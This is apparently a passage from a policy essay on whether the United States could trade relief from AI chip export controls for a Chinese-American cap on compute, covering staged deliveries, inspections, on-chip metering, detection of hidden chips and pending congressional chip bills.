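| Equal ceiling of 10 | The leader, which retires 2 units | Not necessarily | Up to 9 units |
| Freeze at 12 and 1 | Both | Yes | None, unless the leader shrinks |
| Cap on single runs | Mainly the leader | Not in the size of its largest run, but still in total compute | Any amount, though more chips make cheating faster |

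The cap on runs fits best with chip relief, because the rival can accept more chips without exceeding it. The danger is that either side might suddenly start a much larger run. With 1 unit, the rival would need 600 days for a run ten times the permitted size. With 5 units after relief, it would need only 120. The leader could do it in 50 days either way, so the rival has more to fear from a breach than the leader. Beijing could reasonably argue that it needs extra chips for its own security, so it could catch up if the Americans cheated.

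AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests another way to decide how far to ease the controls. Washington would aim to keep its advantage at a fixed, favourable level rather than make it as large as possible, and would tie the quality of exported chips to the best that China can make. In the article's example, the leader could sell the rival 1 unit for every 12 it added itself. American politicians would find this easier to accept than equality, but the rival would stay behind and both countries could keep adding computing power without limit.

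The INF negotiators avoided most of these arguments by agreeing on zero. Nobody had to decide whether the Soviet Union deserved as many missiles as the United States, and neither country used its missiles for anything else. Zero chips would also be the safest limit on AI. Scher and colleagues think that if governments dismantled all AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because the same chips run existing AI services, which they want to preserve. Their ban on large training runs is the nearest equivalent to the INF rule, since each country would be allowed none. But a hall full of AI chips would not be a violation in itself, as an SS-20 was, so an inspector who found one would still have to learn what the chips were doing.

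Better methods would also make the cap less effective over time. The draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations in three years would achieve what takes about 2.7 × 10^25 now. The draft would therefore restrict research too, including research into better AI chips and how to make them. This may be the hardest term in the draft for China, which would have to stop closing the gap in chipmaking while the United States kept a veto over its equipment purchases.

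### Promises either side could break

If the United States delivered its chips first, China could keep them and ignore the cap. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Beijing has little willingness to make and keep robust promises on AI safety. If China moved first, by registering its chips and stopping its largest runs, Washington could use the information, benefit from the delay, and then reimpose the controls. Beijing would have good reason to worry about that after the reversals over the H20. The deal could also fail without either government planning to cheat, because a new president might see things differently or a new discovery might make a large training run look irresistible.

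The draft treaty tries to solve this by deterring withdrawal. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or permanently disable its larger chip clusters and chipmaking machines. It is hard to imagine either the United States or China complying after deciding that its vital interests required it to leave. Scher and colleagues admit the difficulty and point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

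Some proposals go further. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could also need regular approval from several governments to keep working. Or countries could move important data centres to third countries, whose governments could seize the chips if either side broke the agreement. The switches would be fairly frightening, because anyone who stole the codes could shut down the clusters too. Data centres abroad are more practical, and Chinese companies already rent many.

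### Delivering the chips in stages

Instalments would limit what each side could lose. Suppose the relief is meant to raise the rival from 1 unit of compute to 5. If the leader delivers half a unit every six months, a rival that breaks the agreement after a year has 2 units instead of 5. The prospect of losing the remaining deliveries gives the rival a reason to comply. In return, the rival could release its information gradually, starting with its largest data centres.

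After the last instalment of chips, China would have nothing more to wait for and so less reason to keep complying. But chips wear out, and Washington could make replacements depend on continued compliance. If chips last five years, a country with 4 units of American chips would need to replace 0.8 units a year to maintain its stock. This incentive would work only while China could not make good enough replacements itself, so it would fade as Chinese factories improved.

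Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar condition for the whole world. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose AI regulation an international agency had certified could import advanced chips. The agreement would first register each chip under an identity number, then add random audits, and later require security features on the chips. Access to chips is a strong incentive to join for a country that makes none, but a weaker one for China, which has its own chip industry and has been turning H200s away. China also took 24 years to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

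Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route. The United States and China would first make joint declarations about dangerous uses of AI. They would then set up secure channels between officials, confidentially tell each other every year where their data centres are and how big they are, and give notice of large training runs. They would adopt caps only after testing ways to verify compliance. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September resembles one of the early steps. The United States could let China buy a few chips at each later step, although neither government has proposed this.

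### Keeping the chips under watch

Inspectors could start work with existing technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes teams that would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A company could log all its computing, and inspectors could rerun parts of it to see whether the results matched. They would need to do this on a computer that both governments trusted not to leak the company's secrets, and no such computer exists.

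Slowing the connections between chips may be more practical. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it. A chip answering a user's question only has to send out a little text. Engineers could therefore put chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Chinese companies could use these groups to serve customers but not, with present methods, to train a very large model. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment and physical access to check it.

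Washington could sell chips on this condition, which would reduce the conflict between chip relief and the limit. On the earlier assumptions, a group of 128 H100s working alone would need about seven and a half months to reach 10^24 operations, and more than 60 years to reach 10^26. But researchers are learning to train models over slow connections, which would weaken the restriction. The restriction also wouldn't stop anyone from using the chips to run many copies of a model that searches for software flaws.

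Remote access is easier to monitor than chips in China. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how those chips are connected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such records as usable now. It also cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. The software was tested in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically measured how well it works when a customer tries to disguise the training.

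If Washington offered rented compute in exchange for a cap, it could watch for breaches and cut off the supply if it found one. Beijing would dislike the offer because American companies could see roughly what their Chinese customers were doing, and Washington could stop the work halfway through. A data centre in a third country, with inspectors from both sides, would be fairer. But it would cover only the rented chips, and the cap would also have to apply to China's own chips and to American ones.

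### Building the checks into the chip

If each chip could reliably record how many operations it performed, inspectors would need to visit less often. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its built-in software. One proposed design would spread 10,000 tiny security circuits across a chip, taking up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Each circuit would stop working when its allowance ran out. Another design would place a separate guard processor in a sealed case, where it could check everything going in and out.

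Ansari examined 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take between 18 months and four years to develop secure metering. Getting enough of the new chips into use would then take about four more years. If the work began now, it would be finished in roughly 2032 to 2034, well after American leverage may have started to shrink. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful in 2024, when they thought engineers could design and test one version of the guard processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms.

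Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can tell when someone has tampered with it. This standard is easier to meet, and the International Atomic Energy Agency applies it to seals on nuclear material. The political difficulty remains, because Chinese officials who suspected a backdoor in the H20 would have to accept chips that officially contain one. They might agree if American companies had to use the same hardware and Chinese engineers could inspect the design. Huawei would also have to build the hardware into its own chips, or the agreement would cover only imported ones.

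### Finding undeclared chips

All these methods apply to chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals and divides the work into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two to remain possible even if a small number of chips becomes enough to break the rules. In the worst case, inspectors could cut the power to a known data centre, and governments could halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips. They expect finding hidden chips to become impossible much sooner.

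Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly from its cooling equipment. On the earlier assumptions, a site of that size could complete a run of 10^24 operations in three days. A run of 10^26 would take about 290 days, giving an informer or a spy much more time to notice. A looser cap is therefore easier to check, but it also permits more dangerous models. Cheating would become easier each year as developers learned to do more with fewer operations.

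In the data Koopmanschap and Barten use, the world had about 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Researchers traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. They estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Before signing, each government would want to know how many of these the other had.

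Scher and Thiergart say that export controls make monitoring easier by keeping compute in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to take part. But the controls also encourage smuggling, and inspectors will struggle to find smuggled chips. If Washington allowed chip sales to China, it would have a serial number and an address for each chip sold. Easing the controls might therefore give inspectors a better record of China's new chips, but not of the ones it already has.

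TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced new chips in Taiwan, which could not easily sign a treaty alongside Beijing. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections under a special agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar agreement could cover TSMC's factories.

### Congress and the defence bill

A president who agreed to this trade would need the legal power to carry it out, and Congress is close to removing part of that power. The AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would require the government to refuse licences for chips more powerful than the H200. According to Esposito and Sergi, writing in April, the bill would also give Congress 30 days to review, and possibly block, any licence to sell advanced AI chips to an adversary. By then the House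 had passed a separate bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22. Another proposal, the MATCH Act, would ban sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to all of China and press allies to do the same.

In July lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures into the annual defence bill, and Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By October the House had passed its version of the bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from lawmakers to attach three chip bills to the defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*,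 reports that they would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, for at least 18 months. The government could still license sales of the H200 case by case.

Before this becomes law, both chambers have to pass the final bill and Trump has to sign it, and such provisions can be removed late in the process. The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers first, passed the Senate as part of the previous defence bill, but negotiators dropped it after the White House objected.

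If the ban takes effect around the new year, it will last until at least the middle of 2028. That covers most of the time Washington can probably wait without losing much leverage. The president could still offer H200s, memory or remote access, but not the chips that China would find hardest to replace. If the final text also keeps the 30-day review, Congress could object to every instalment of a staged deal.

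A statutory ban makes the threat to withhold chips more believable, because Beijing could no longer expect Trump to sell Blackwell chips for soybeans or magnets. But Beijing would also find it harder to believe that he could lift the ban in return for a compute limit, and might prefer to wait out the 18 months. Congress could deal with this by letting the president suspend the ban once he certifies that China has accepted a limit and that inspectors can check it.

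### The army and the companies

Many members of Congress want the controls for reasons that a compute limit would not address. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told them that selling H200s would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization". He had in mind nuclear weapons design, cyber warfare, drones and surveillance. A cap on training runs would allow all of these, because a Chinese laboratory could use its chips to simulate a warhead without training any AI. The draft treaty could make the problem worse, since it allows inspections of military and intelligence data centres to be less intrusive. Washington would probably want the same privacy for its own sites.

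The opposition comes from both parties. Sullivan, who introduced the controls under Biden, called the H200 decision "nuts", according to the Carnegie Endowment. Like the cruise missile in the 1970s, the controls now have supporters who would not want them traded. American Compass wants outright bans, but it also wants every controlled chip to carry a means of checking its location, which would help inspectors under a treaty. Location checks may be the easiest place to start, because people who distrust any deal with China want them anyway.

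American AI companies would have to accept the limit too. Goldstein and Salib report that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development in the autumn. According to the AI Futures Project, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter over the summer asking the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to pace AI development. This support is surprising, and it makes a limit more plausible than it would have been a year ago.

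However, they have not agreed to any particular limit. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means or how to enforce it. Under the draft treaty, a company would have to show an international body all the code and data for any training run above 10^22 operations, then wait for a Chinese official to approve the run. An executive who would welcome a slower race might still refuse those terms. Under an equal ceiling of 10 units, American owners would have to retire a sixth of their compute. If the government took the chips, the Constitution would require it to pay for them.

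Nvidia has a strong reason to support relief from chip controls, since its CEO, Jensen Huang, has estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. It would gain much less from a ceiling on compute, which would limit how many chips its customers can use.
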